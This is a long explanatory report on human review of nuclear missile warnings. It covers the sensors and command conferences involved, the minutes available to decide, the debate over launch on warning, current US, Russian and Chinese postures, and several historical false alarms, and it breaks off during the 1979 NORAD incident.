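# Human review of nuclear attack warnings when there are only minutes to decide

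## How does a missile warning reach the person who decides?

A nuclear early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects missile launches and reports them to a country's leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first such systems during the Cold War, once each side had missiles that could reach the other in about half an hour. Some nuclear-armed states plan to be able to fire back before the first warhead lands, which leaves people only minutes to judge whether a warning is true. A spent rocket falling out of orbit, exercise data in a live computer and a single faulty chip have all caused false alarms.

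The American system is the best documented. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described it for the Senate after those alarms, and Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, modelled it step by step. The fullest public official text is Strategic Instruction 534-16, a partly blacked-out 111-page document issued in 2011 by US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained it in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. The institute's director, Hayes (2026), quotes it at length in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (NUDET is short for nuclear detonation). Hayes says a newer instruction may have superseded it, but he thinks the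 basic design still holds. The whole nuclear command network has some 250 separate systems, by one estimate given in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and the Pentagon is replacing many of them.

### From the launch to the command post

A ballistic missile's motors burn for the first few minutes of flight, and infrared satellites can detect the hot exhaust. The United States had six Space-Based Infrared System satellites, its current type, in orbit in mid-2025, according to Breaking Defense's *First Next Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025). The first successor satellite was complete and available for launch in January 2026, according to Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm.

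A satellite sends its data to a ground station, where computers analyse the signal and an operator sees the result. Instruction 534-16 divides the work from this point into three roles. *Detection* means picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. *Discrimination* means working out whether the event threatens the United States, its forces or its allies, based on direction of flight, location and other factors. *Notification* means sending the result to command centres, by voice or from computer to computer, with enough detail on who, what, when and where for somebody to make a decision.

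If a missile is launched from a Russian silo towards North America, satellites soon detect the burn of its motors. Minutes later it comes within range of large ground radars. The instruction lists radars in Alaska, Greenland, England, California and Massachusetts, and Marsh lists another in North Dakota. The radars can follow the missile after its motors have stopped, and computers use its track to calculate where it will come down.

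In 1980 this information went to four command posts: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado that assesses attacks on North America; Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which was in charge of the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and that centre's alternate in Maryland. Hart and Goldwater report that the satellites, and the coastal radars that watched for missiles from submarines, sent data directly to all four posts. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis of the same data. A duty officer in Nebraska could therefore compare NORAD's analysis of a submarine attack with a display that did not depend on NORAD's computers. All other sensors reported only to NORAD, so the other posts had to rely on NORAD's account of what those sensors detected.

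When an indication came in, Marsh writes, NORAD's Missile Warning Center telephoned the sensor site to ask whether the operators there saw the same thing on their displays. A second centre checked whether the object was one of the more than 4,000 already in orbit, a third reported on solar activity, and an intelligence centre added whatever it knew, such as word of a scheduled test. NORAD's commander then combined these reports into one judgement.

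### Why the system wants both heat and an echo

The main technical safeguard is the two-sensor rule, which specialists call "dual phenomenology". Two physically different kinds of sensor, in practice the infrared satellites and the radars, must confirm an attack.

The pairing works because the two kinds of sensor measure different things. An infrared satellite compares a patch of heat with previously recorded missile signatures. Sunlight on cloud or a fierce fire can look similar, but neither produces a radar echo from an object climbing through space. A radar detects solid objects, including many in space that are not missiles, but a dead rocket stage has no burning motor for a satellite to detect. Two infrared satellites would locate a launch more accurately than one, and the instruction calls for that kind of stereo view for its regional warnings. But both satellites can mistake the same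 reflection for a launch, so a second satellite does not count as a second kind of evidence.

The rule works only where both kinds of sensor cover the area in question. The instruction rates a sensor system "green" when it covers 75 percent of the threat area, so a green system can still leave part of that area uncovered. The rule also protects only against errors in the sensors. Satellite and radar data end up in the same computers, and a fault there can produce a convincing false warning of an attack that no sensor reported. Marsh calculates how rarely satellite and radar false alarms would coincide by assuming they are statistically independent, which is reasonable for sun glint and orbital debris but not for a fault in shared equipment.

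A second sensor also doesn't help when the missiles are real but aren't part of an attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House report published by the National Security Archive, a non-governmental research group, the resulting alert ended after five minutes, when both tracked missiles had come down in Kamchatka. The sensors had detected the launches correctly, but it took a few more minutes of flight to establish that they weren't an attack.

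### The three conferences

Command posts judged a warning together, on an open line. This call is an assessment conference, and in the 1980s it had three levels.

| Conference | Who took part | What moved the warning up |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four command posts | NORAD's commander judged that there might be a threat to North America |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers as well, among them the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The threat persisted and NORAD's commander had enough confidence in it |
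| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | No higher level: the president decided on a response |

Most events went no further than the duty officers. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, the defense secretary's memorandum to President Carter, explains that the officers quickly dismissed Soviet test launches because the tracks generally pointed somewhere harmless. A few events lasted long enough for Strategic Air Command to take precautions such as alerting its crews. A threat assessment conference led to more precautions, because its purpose was both to assess the threat and to start protecting the bombers and command aircraft in case it was real.

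Published accounts differ somewhat on how much confidence in a warning was enough to move it to the next stage, partly because they describe different years. In a White House table of February 1977, also from the National Security Archive, a threat assessment conference immediately becomes a missile attack conference if NORAD's assessment is "medium or high". Until then, the only person from the White House on the line is a communications duty officer. The national security adviser joins at the missile attack conference, and the president joins when the senior person on the call requests it. Marsh's account, eight years later, has only "low" and "high" confidence, and ties "high" to confirmation by more than one family of sensors. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) requires a second sensor system one step earlier, before a threat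 assessment conference can begin.

A warning could fail to reach the defense secretary if nothing confirmed it. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a White House memorandum, Odom (1979) describes being woken at four in the morning because one radar on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile. The officer in charge at the Pentagon considered a further call that would have brought in the defense secretary, but decided against it when no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

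The two-sensor rule gives less protection when time is short or during a crisis. In Marsh's timeline, if waiting for the second kind of sensor would use up the minutes left, NORAD's commander convenes the missile attack conference "with or without" it and tells the president that confidence is low. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of fast launch, found that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of the three justified high confidence. *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks"* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes his conclusion that international tension could supply one positive and a false alarm from a single sensor the other. In a crisis, NORAD was even prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. If Blair is right, the rule was weakest when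 leaders would have been readiest to believe a warning.

The levels have since changed, at least in name. Instruction 534-16 mentions "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) says only that the president would take part in an emergency conference.

### Launch on warning and riding out

The process is rushed because an enemy knows where land-based missile silos are, and a leader who expects to lose the missiles can fire them before they are hit. *Launch on warning* means firing back after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands. The alternative is *riding out* the attack, which means waiting until it has landed and then deciding how to respond with whatever survives, such as submarines at sea.

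The official American term for launch on warning is "launch under attack". The National Security Archive (2019) found in declassified records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two phrases identically during the Cold War. Strategic Air Command, however, used "launch under attack" only for a launch that waited for confirmation of the attack. Some analysts, including Marsh and later Barrett and colleagues, distinguish the terms by how many types of sensor must detect the attack, with one being enough for launch on warning and two needed for launch under attack. That distinction is useful for estimating risk, but the broad sense that covers both terms matters more for the person reviewing a warning, because in either case the only evidence is sensor reports and nothing has yet exploded.

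American officials argued about launching on warning from the start. Harold Brown, before he became defense secretary, thought the option would make a strike on the silos risky and unattractive for Moscow. Robert McNamara, an earlier defense secretary, reportedly told an Air Force general that the country would never launch on warning while he held the job, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived. By about 1960, analysts at the National Security Council had noticed the underlying difficulty, which is that missiles, unlike bombers, can't be called back after they are launched on a doubtful warning.

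### Two ways to be wrong

A country with this option can start a nuclear war by accident if it fires when there is no attack, or it can fail to answer a real attack. Marsh describes these mistakes as the two types of statistical error and says that lowering the probability of one must raise the probability of the other.

For a fixed sensor, reducing false alarms means missing more real launches. Somebody has to choose how strong a signal must be to count as a launch, and a strong reflection can produce the same signal as a weak missile. If the threshold is *t*, the false-alarm rate is the probability that a harmless event gives a signal above *t*, and the miss rate is the probability that a real launch gives one below it. Raising *t* lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the miss rate, while lowering *t* does the opposite. According to the instruction, the rate of anomalous reports is "adjustable"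 in all three of its roles, but nobody can bring it to zero.

Requiring two sensors to agree also trades fewer false alarms for more missed launches, but on better terms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a satellite and a radar each raise a false alarm on one occasion in 1,000 and each miss one launch in 100. If their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm together about one time in a million, a thousandfold reduction. The pair will fail to confirm almost two launches in 100, nearly double the rate for one sensor. Only better information can reduce both kinds of error together, and that requires a sharper sensor or more time to observe.

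The US military balances speed against accuracy differently for different warnings. Troops within reach of short-range missiles have so little time to take cover that their commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed, a policy called "assured warning". But strategic warning, the kind that reaches the president, must be "unambiguous". Hayes doubts that this is realistic, since real-world information is usually degraded. The requirement is also hard to reconcile with the admission that anomalous reports will always occur.

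### Who reviews what

The people along this chain answer different questions. A sensor operator judges whether the signal is a missile. The operator works closest to the data, knows how the equipment can go wrong, and can report that the local display is empty, but can't see the wider situation and has no say over the response.

The assessing commander, who is at NORAD when the warning concerns North America, judges whether the missiles amount to an attack. This commander has more evidence to compare than the other reviewers, with data from several sensors, intelligence, and telephone contact with the sites. In the 1980s the commander could end the process by declaring that there was no threat, but could not order a nuclear strike. The head of Strategic Air Command could order the bombers to take off so that they would survive an attack, but they would fly to holding positions and wait.

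The president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and can ask advisers what to do if there is time. The president joins last, after others have done the comparing, and receives their assessment and its level of confidence. A president who doubts the warning can ask questions or decline to fire. The commander and the operators are still responsible for checking the signal itself, and any missiles would continue to approach while they do so.

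## Why are there only minutes, and what uses them up?

A missile fired from Russia takes 25 to 30 minutes to reach the United States. One fired from a submarine near the coast takes 4 to 15 minutes, depending on the submarine's position and the flight path its crew chooses. The missile from Russia spends most of its flight in space. Its motors burn for several hundred seconds, and by the end of the burn it is about 200 kilometres up and travelling at 7 kilometres a second. An upper stage then releases warheads on separate courses over several hundred more seconds. The warheads coast for about 1,000 seconds, climbing to some 1,000 kilometres, and fall through the atmosphere in the last minute or so. These figures come from Marsh's thesis, which also works out how much of the flight each step of the American response would use.

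Somebody reviewing a warning has much less than the missile's full flight time, because detecting the missile uses up the start of the flight and launching a response needs time at the end. The *decision window* runs from a usable warning to the last moment at which crews could still carry out an order to launch.

### Thirty minutes from a silo

In Marsh's timeline, an infrared satellite flags a possible missile within 30 seconds of launch. A fuller report, with the probable launch point and direction, follows over the next minute and a half. Computers then take another half-minute to classify the event as a threat or no threat. After two and a half minutes, NORAD has a warning from one kind of sensor.

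Confirmation from the second kind of sensor takes longer, because a radar can't detect a missile until it has climbed above the radar's horizon. Marsh allows three to seven minutes for this, depending on the radar and the missile's path, so meeting the two-sensor rule takes longer than any other step before the president's turn. NORAD's commander then needs about 30 seconds to declare high or low confidence, and by that point 6 to 10 minutes of the flight have passed.

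The launch needs time as well. Staff have to encrypt the order, and crews have to decrypt it, check that it is genuine and operate the missiles. Marsh allows three minutes if everything works, but thinks six is more realistic once people have to get over the shock of receiving a real order. Her figures, in minutes, give these two timelines:

| Step | Missile from a silo | Missile from a submarine 1,000 miles offshore |
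|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 12 |
| Satellite detection and report | 2 | 2 |
| Computer evaluation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait for radar confirmation | 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 |
| Commander's assessment | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sending the order and launching | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
| Left for the president | 14 to 21 | 0 to 3 |

The assessment conferences use up little of the president's time because the officers talk while the radars are still searching. When Marsh adds the calls to her model, at about a minute each, the president's time in the best case drops from 21 minutes to 20 and a half. If the calls run longer, the president loses the extra minutes.

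### Twelve minutes from a submarine

Detecting a missile, confirming the attack and launching a response take as long for a missile fired from nearby as for one fired from far away, so a shorter flight reduces almost only the time left to decide. In the best case, the president has three minutes. In the worst case, radar confirms the attack nine and a half minutes after the missile's launch, which is after the deadline for sending an order.

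The president has no time to decide if the missile's flight takes no more time than the other steps combined. By Marsh's figures, those steps take 9 minutes when everything goes quickly and 16 when both the radar and the launch are slow. She puts flights from submarines at 15 minutes or less, so on the slow figures a president could not wait for confirmation of a submarine attack and still launch before the first warhead landed. In her model, a submarine 500 miles offshore, about as close as it could come and still hit its target, leaves no time at all for a decision. Its missile has to fly a steep path, which delays radar confirmation while shortening the whole flight.

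A president could gain some time by acting on the satellite warning alone, without waiting for radar. With the 12-minute flight, that would leave three to six minutes to decide. Marsh expects any president with peaceful intentions to wait for the radar anyway. But waiting for radar is an awkward safety rule, because it uses up the largest share of the available time in the attack that leaves the least.

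A Pentagon report from mid-1981, which the National Security Archive has published, was even more pessimistic. It assumed that submarine missiles would strike at command posts and communications, leaving the Americans three and a half minutes from the moment the first missile broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedure was fast enough to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order in that time, even with forces already on full alert.

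### How long does a launch take?

Estimates of the last step differ by more than Marsh's three or six minutes. In 1975 analysts at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, calculated that America's land-based Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The aerospace company McDonnell Douglas counted 11 minutes for the launch crews and 4 more for decoding and transmitting the command. The crews had once needed only 6 minutes, but the Air Force set the interval at 11 so that no crew would try to launch before all of them had finished their preparations. Bruce Blair, who served in one of those crews in the early 1970s, told the Archive that this was wrong for his time and that launching took three minutes at most. Blair (2018) writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that up to 400 missiles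 could leave their silos less than five minutes after the order.

The RAND and Blair figures differ less than they seem to, because they measure to different endpoints. A warhead exploding at a silo can still destroy a missile that has just left it, so RAND's seven minutes is the more cautious number to subtract. That would leave the president 13 to 17 minutes if the attacking missile came from a silo, and no time if it came from a submarine.

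### What the president does with the time

Marsh's 14 to 21 minutes are what remains after the other steps, assuming the president is on the line as soon as NORAD's commander has an assessment. Blair's account of the protocol describes what else must happen in that time.

A military aide who stays near the president carries the "football", a satchel containing the war plans and a single page setting out the main options. The president joins a conference by secure telephone or in the bunker under the White House. The head of Strategic Command explains the options and their consequences in a briefing that may last only 30 seconds in the most threatening situations. The president can then consult advisers, though Blair says the president may be under pressure to "deliberate and decide" in six minutes or less.

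Once the president chooses a war plan, staff in the Pentagon's war room ask for a code from a card known as the "biscuit" to confirm who is speaking, which takes a few seconds. They have been listening and have already begun to draft the order. They need a couple of minutes to send it, and the message is shorter than a tweet. It contains the war plan, the time to fire, a code that unlocks the weapons, and another code that crews compare with the one in their safe. Underground launch crews can finish their checklist in little more than a minute.

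Blair also says that warning crews have three minutes from the first sensor reports to make a preliminary assessment. With the 30-second briefing, six minutes for the decision and just under five for the launch, the total is about 14 and a half minutes. That is nearly all of the 15-minute flight he gives for a submarine missile and half of a flight from a Russian silo. Yet even for an attack from Russian silos, Blair said the president would have at most 10 minutes, in an account published by The Japan Times (2017). In *Launch on Warning*, Burr (2001) suggests that a president facing one of the false alarms of Jimmy Carter's time would have had three to seven minutes.

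The time it takes to find people probably explains some of the gap between these numbers and Marsh's. According to Blair, key advisers often didn't join the call in time during exercises and real alerts over foreign missile launches. Sometimes none joined, leaving only the president and the head of Strategic Command. Presidents may also be asleep, travelling or on the way to somewhere safer, where communications are less reliable.

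Blair calls the resulting pressure "jamming" the president. Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, gave a similar account. He said that official policy held that the country could absorb a first wave of attacks, but that the military never accepted this in practice and built a process strongly biased towards launching before the first warhead arrived.

Strategic Command has tried to gain time by starting the process earlier than NORAD, before anyone has confirmed an attack or even before a foreign missile has been launched. This gives everyone more minutes but weaker evidence. Blair writes that even the worst false alarms of the Cold War never reached the president, whereas presidents heard of ambiguous threats on several occasions in the decade or so before 2018.

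### Why impact is a deadline

A missile's flight time limits the decision only if a country wants to respond before the missile lands. A country that plans to ride out an attack could spend days or weeks on its response, and it would also find out whether the warning was true. Marsh points out that if the computers predict an impact in 10 minutes and the officers are still arguing after 15, there has probably been no launch.

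The country has only minutes to decide because of what it would lose by waiting, starting with the missiles in its silos. Submarines at sea don't create this pressure because, as Blair notes, they can wait months for instructions. Bombers fall in between, since they can take off on a warning and return if it proves false.

Command posts and communications are vulnerable too, and this vulnerability is harder to remove. Submarines that survive are of little use if no one with authority is left to give them orders. Blair wants to scrap the silo-based missiles and give up launch on warning, and he therefore puts protecting the command system ahead of buying new weapons.

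American officials understood early that the deadline resulted from the country's choice of nuclear forces. In 1970 Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary then negotiating missile limits with Moscow, set out what the United States could do if its missile silos became vulnerable. It could acquire the means to strike first, adopt launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and move entirely to sea. Nitze thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, but he conceded that the country might be forced to adopt it if its silos were vulnerable.

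### From an idea to an option in the war plan

The idea was by then more than a decade old. In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to President Eisenhower, told him that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch would let the United States fire its own missiles before it lost them. The equipment of the time could hardly have done this, because the first large radars gave about 15 minutes' warning and the earliest missiles, which ran on liquid fuel, could take that long to launch.

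Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, wrote to a senator in 1961 that 15 minutes was enough time for officials to assess the warning, confer with the president and launch all the bombers on alert and many of the missiles. Burr doubts that the missiles could have launched that quickly. McNamara was describing what the forces could do, but he reportedly vowed never to launch on warning, which suggests that he didn't want them to do it. In 1962 he also refused to deploy infrared warning satellites, partly because early warning mattered less now that missiles in stronger silos could survive an attack.

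New equipment soon made a fast response possible. The first Minuteman missiles went into their silos during the Cuban missile crisis, and the Air Force secretary told President Kennedy that all 20 in the first group could be launched within 30 seconds once they were on normal alert. Infrared satellites arrived in the early 1970s and roughly doubled the warning time.

Public statements about firing on warning then began to differ from what crews practised. In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command had considered a "pindown" attack, in which warheads from submarines would explode above the silo fields to stop American missiles from launching. They judged firing on warning the best military response but thought it politically unacceptable. In 1969 the Nixon White House was preparing to tell journalists that firing on warning was dangerous and irresponsible, and the following year American negotiators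 quoted the defense secretary's hope that no administration would adopt it. Blair remembers practising firing on warning a hundred times as a launch officer between 1972 and 1974.

President Ford's advisers preferred to leave Moscow unsure whether the United States would launch its missiles on warning of an attack. The Air Force planned a demonstration in which a satellite warning would lead to the launch of a Minuteman missile from California, but the deputy defense secretary cancelled it. Under Carter, the Pentagon studied launch on warning again in 1978 and found it operational but unattractive. The analysts wrote that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but that policy shouldn't require it. They added that the country would need a way to transfer authority quickly to a well-briefed successor if communications with the president failed.

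Harold Brown, by then defense secretary, supported the option as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence. It entered the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American nuclear war plan, on October 1, 1979, and at first involved only Minuteman missiles. That autumn William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, wrote a memo asking for its removal. He argued that the warning system was "just not good enough" to show that an attack on the silos was under way, and he also objected to the choice of targets. The memo probably went no further than his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. A few weeks later, exercise data produced a false warning at NORAD of a massive attack.

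Presidents then neither adopted launch on warning nor forbade it. Carter's 1980 directive on nuclear targeting said that it was not American policy but required plans for it. Ronald Reagan's directive, NSDD-13, said that the United States would not "rely on" it in an "irrevocable manner" and that Soviet planners must remain very uncertain how the country would respond. Bombers, which could turn back, had to be ready to take off on warning. During the 1980s the war plan's launch-on-warning option grew to include bombers and submarine missiles, which made it one of the plan's major attacks.

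### The case for launch on warning

Supporters of launch on warning argue that a strike on silos is worth making only if the missiles are still inside, and that a country with this ability may already have fired them. Frank Perez, an intelligence analyst at the State Department in the early 1970s, thought Soviet observers would be able to detect the ability and that it would deter them. It would also protect a large investment in silos without the expense of hiding the missiles or building defenses around them.

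Critics inside the government accepted some of this but doubted that the country should depend on it. RAND's analysts wanted the ability to launch on warning for its deterrent value, but they opposed announcing such a policy and didn't think the survival of land-based missiles important enough to justify "such an awesome commitment". The Pentagon's 1978 study concluded that launching under attack was no substitute for missiles that could survive an attack. The 1981 findings also weaken the argument, because if submarine missiles can disable the command system in three and a half minutes, an attacker could prevent the launch that is supposed to deter the attack.

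The argument from uncertainty avoids that difficulty because it only requires that the attacker be unable to rule out a launch. The launch doesn't have to work every time, and the president doesn't even have to intend it. Brent Scowcroft, Ford's national security adviser, said it did no harm for the United States to appear irrational to Moscow on this point. Uncertainty seems to be the best argument for keeping the option, since even a small chance of retaliation by hundreds of missiles is a very large risk for an attacker.

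But the uncertainty affects both sides. Gerard Smith, who led the American team in the arms talks, granted that Soviet doubts might have some deterrent value, but he thought it more dangerous for Moscow to misunderstand American policy. K. Wayne Smith, a White House analyst, warned that launch on warning could encourage one side to act too early in a crisis. To look believable, the option also needs crews, checklists and regular exercises, so the people on the call have been rehearsing a launch that the president may regard as a bluff. Butler complained that this machinery had come to push the president towards using the option.

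### The case against launch on warning

The most obvious objection is that the warning may be false. McDonnell Douglas's analysts answered that a false alarm in any one system was very unlikely, and that the chance of two different kinds of sensor reporting the same imaginary attack was "infinitesimal". That is true only if the sensors fail independently, and a fault in the computers they share could mislead everyone at once. There must also be time to wait for the second sensor, and a submarine attack may not leave enough. The two-sensor rule therefore protects much better against false warnings of missiles launched from silos than against false warnings of missiles launched from submarines.

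Odom's objection to the targets would apply even if the warning were true. The option in the 1979 plan was aimed at Soviet silos, which would be empty if their missiles were already in flight, and at some conventional military targets. Using it might therefore provoke a major Soviet response without doing much to limit the damage. If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first attack could destroy many of the American warheads in the second.

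Planners' answer was to change the targets. The Carter administration's targeting review had recommended a broad set of military and command targets, chosen to limit civilian deaths, and Perez had suggested firing 200 to 300 missiles at valuable military sites away from cities. The Archive's editors doubt that this would have spared many people, since so many Soviet military targets were near towns. Choosing such targets also weakens the argument for speed, because a headquarters or a factory will usually still be there the next day. If the strike can wait, the only remaining reason to fire within minutes is that the missiles might be destroyed before they are launched.

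Finally, opponents say that the United States could retaliate without its silos, because it has submarines. Richard Correll, an admiral who now heads Strategic Command, gave the usual reply in 2025, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. He wrote that land-based missiles are the most responsive part of the force, and are so widely spread that nobody could destroy them without a full-scale attack on the American homeland. That gives an enemy good reason to hesitate and helps explain why the country keeps the silos. But an enemy would need just as many warheads to destroy them if American policy were to ride out the attack. To justify launching the missiles before they are hit, one must also show that those lost would be essential to retaliation, or that the command system might not last long enough to use the submarines.

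### Who is prepared to fire on warning now?

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, the United States has consistently kept its forces ready since the Cold War to launch promptly on news of an incoming attack if the president authorises it. George W. Bush criticised this policy as a candidate, and Barack Obama told the Pentagon to rely on it less, but neither changed it. Congress also barred the executive from taking the missiles off alert, under a law in force from 1996. Correll opposes lowering the alert level and supports the president's sole authority to order a launch.

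The thinking behind the posture may be changing in part. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators there would be no formal review of nuclear posture, as the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* reports. But by August the Pentagon was planning new guidance on using nuclear weapons, with more emphasis on limited and regional strikes. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) cites an NBC News report that the guidance will put less weight on "damage limitation", which includes destroying enemy weapons before they can be fired. If so, American missiles would have fewer targets they needed to hit quickly, though the silos would be as exposed as before.

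Russia's posture is harder to establish. The Archive's editors say that Soviet nuclear strategy is largely undocumented and that nobody outside can be sure what part launch on warning played in it. Soviet planners at first thought their sensors were too poor for it, but better sensors and stronger silos made it more plausible by the early 1980s. American intelligence reported in the late 1970s that up to 70 percent of Soviet land-based missiles could be ready to fire in about three minutes. Blair believed that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian planning, but Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that the Soviet Union had no such posture. Vladimir Putin's public remarks in October 2018 strongly suggested that Russia plans to strike back on warning. *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) states that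 both Russia and the United States rely on two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before authorising retaliation.

China's posture is changing the most visibly. According to Korda, the Pentagon's December 2025 annual report says that Beijing is pursuing an "early warning counterstrike" capability similar to launch on warning. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes, which is not much slower than the two and a half minutes in Marsh's American timeline. Large ground radars can probably corroborate the alert in time for China to launch before the first warhead arrives.

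The Pentagon also believes that China has loaded more than 100 of its new silos with solid-fuel missiles. Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists, which monitors the sites with commercial satellite images, has not found enough evidence to confirm that number, though the Pentagon may have other intelligence. In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. According to The Washington Times (2025), the Pentagon took this as a sign that China could launch a group of silo missiles rapidly, as a counterstrike would require, and expects China to continue training through the decade.

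Analysts disagree about the reasons for the change. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Gebara (2026), in testimony to a House committee, described a shift towards launch on warning that would give Chinese leaders new options for nuclear coercion, despite their promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, sees more continuity, in that the size of the force depends on who China's leaders see as their main adversary. Launch on warning is at least formally compatible with a no-first-use promise if the warning is true, but a country that launches on a false warning has used nuclear weapons first.

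It isn't clear what confirmation China would require. Korda infers from the Pentagon's description that China's system is coming to resemble the American and Russian ones, with satellites and radars used to check each other. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom point out that China could have both kinds of sensor without requiring them to agree, and they think it probably has no such rule. They note that a 2020 Chinese military textbook stresses rapid response and barely mentions false alarms, and that a research director in the missile force was praised for removing security measures that slowed down command. Chinese researchers are also working on merging data from several sensors into a single verdict. This evidence is indirect, and Richter and Tom say that no outsider can judge the matter with high confidence.

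China could lower the risk of a mistake by announcing its missile tests in advance. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other such notice, and Blair counts this among the reasons their launches were comparatively easy to interpret. The Pentagon reports that China has shown no interest in discussing a similar arrangement with the United States.

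## What stopped the false alarms on record?

No false alarm on record has led a country to fire a nuclear weapon. Duty officers routinely clear most odd signals, but they have had to judge whether some meant a nuclear attack had begun. For ten such alarms between 1960 and 1995, enough evidence survives to work out why the people on duty rejected them.

### Moonrise over Greenland, October 1960

The first of the big American missile-warning radars, at Thule in Greenland, had been working for less than a week when the moon rose into its view on October 5, 1960, and reflected the radar's pulses. The reflections set off a level-five alarm at NORAD, the highest level, according to the Air Defense Command's official history of the radar network, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*.

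Thule's antennas sent out two fans of pulses, one above the other. A missile climbing over the horizon would cross both, and the computers would then predict where it would land. The moon crossed the lower fan but took another 20 minutes to reach the upper one. The radars gave only about 15 minutes' warning of an attack, so real missiles would have landed by then. NORAD's staff noticed that no impact predictions followed the alarm and treated it as false. They had no other sensor to check, because Thule was the only radar of its kind in operation and infrared satellites were a decade away. The official history records no movement of forces.

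The official history gives only the alarm level, but popular accounts are more dramatic. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty, and in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* the radar reports dozens of missiles. The equipment was so new that engineers hadn't finished calibrating it. They soon found a way to keep echoes from the moon out of the computer. Then vehicles driving near the antennas, test equipment, and the growing number of satellites and fragments in orbit caused false alarms. The engineers fixed each problem after it appeared.

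### A test missile during the Cuban crisis, October 1962

All the American missile-warning radars faced north when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Air Force hurriedly turned three other radars, at Moorestown in New Jersey, Laredo in Texas and Thomasville in Alabama, towards the island. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, reconstructed what happened at these sites from logbooks, unit histories and interviews for his 1993 book, *The Limits of Safety*. *The Role of the Morristown NJ Radar Station* (Kelly, 2012) reproduces long passages from the book.

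Moorestown began watching Cuba on October 24, but Laredo wasn't ready until October 28. On the afternoon of October 26, the Air Force launched a Titan II missile from Florida towards the South Atlantic on a test flight. Nobody had told the Moorestown crew about the launch, and they suddenly saw a missile on their screens. They expected a missile from Cuba to hit within five minutes of being detected. After a few tense minutes, they could see that this one was heading southeast and that the radar predicted no impact in the United States. The alarm seems to have gone no further than their control room.

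The Pentagon had already postponed one launch from Florida because it might frighten Soviet and Cuban forces, but no one had arranged to warn American radar crews about launches. An officer flew to Florida to explain the problem, and the test range changed its procedure the next day.

Moorestown also reported a missile that would hit Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa* attributes the report to a simulation tape that was running when a satellite appeared on the instruments. Neither event would have been alarming on its own. The satellite was coming over the horizon in the direction of Cuba, according to Aspects of History's *Nuclear Near Misses*.

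### Test software at NORAD, November 1979

On November 9, 1979, engineers were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated attack appeared on the live warning display. Nobody could explain how it got there. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff couldn't reproduce the failure. He wasn't sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Many accounts blame a technician who loaded the wrong tape, an explanation that newspapers printed at the time after Pentagon briefings. William Burr, who edited the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), calls that explanation a distortion.

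Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, and the system automatically passed the warning to other command posts in the United States, Canada and Britain. In less than a minute, officers in Nebraska and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected no missiles. NORAD staff noticed similar contradictions at about the same time. The Pentagon's duty director called a threat assessment conference, which rejected the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm.

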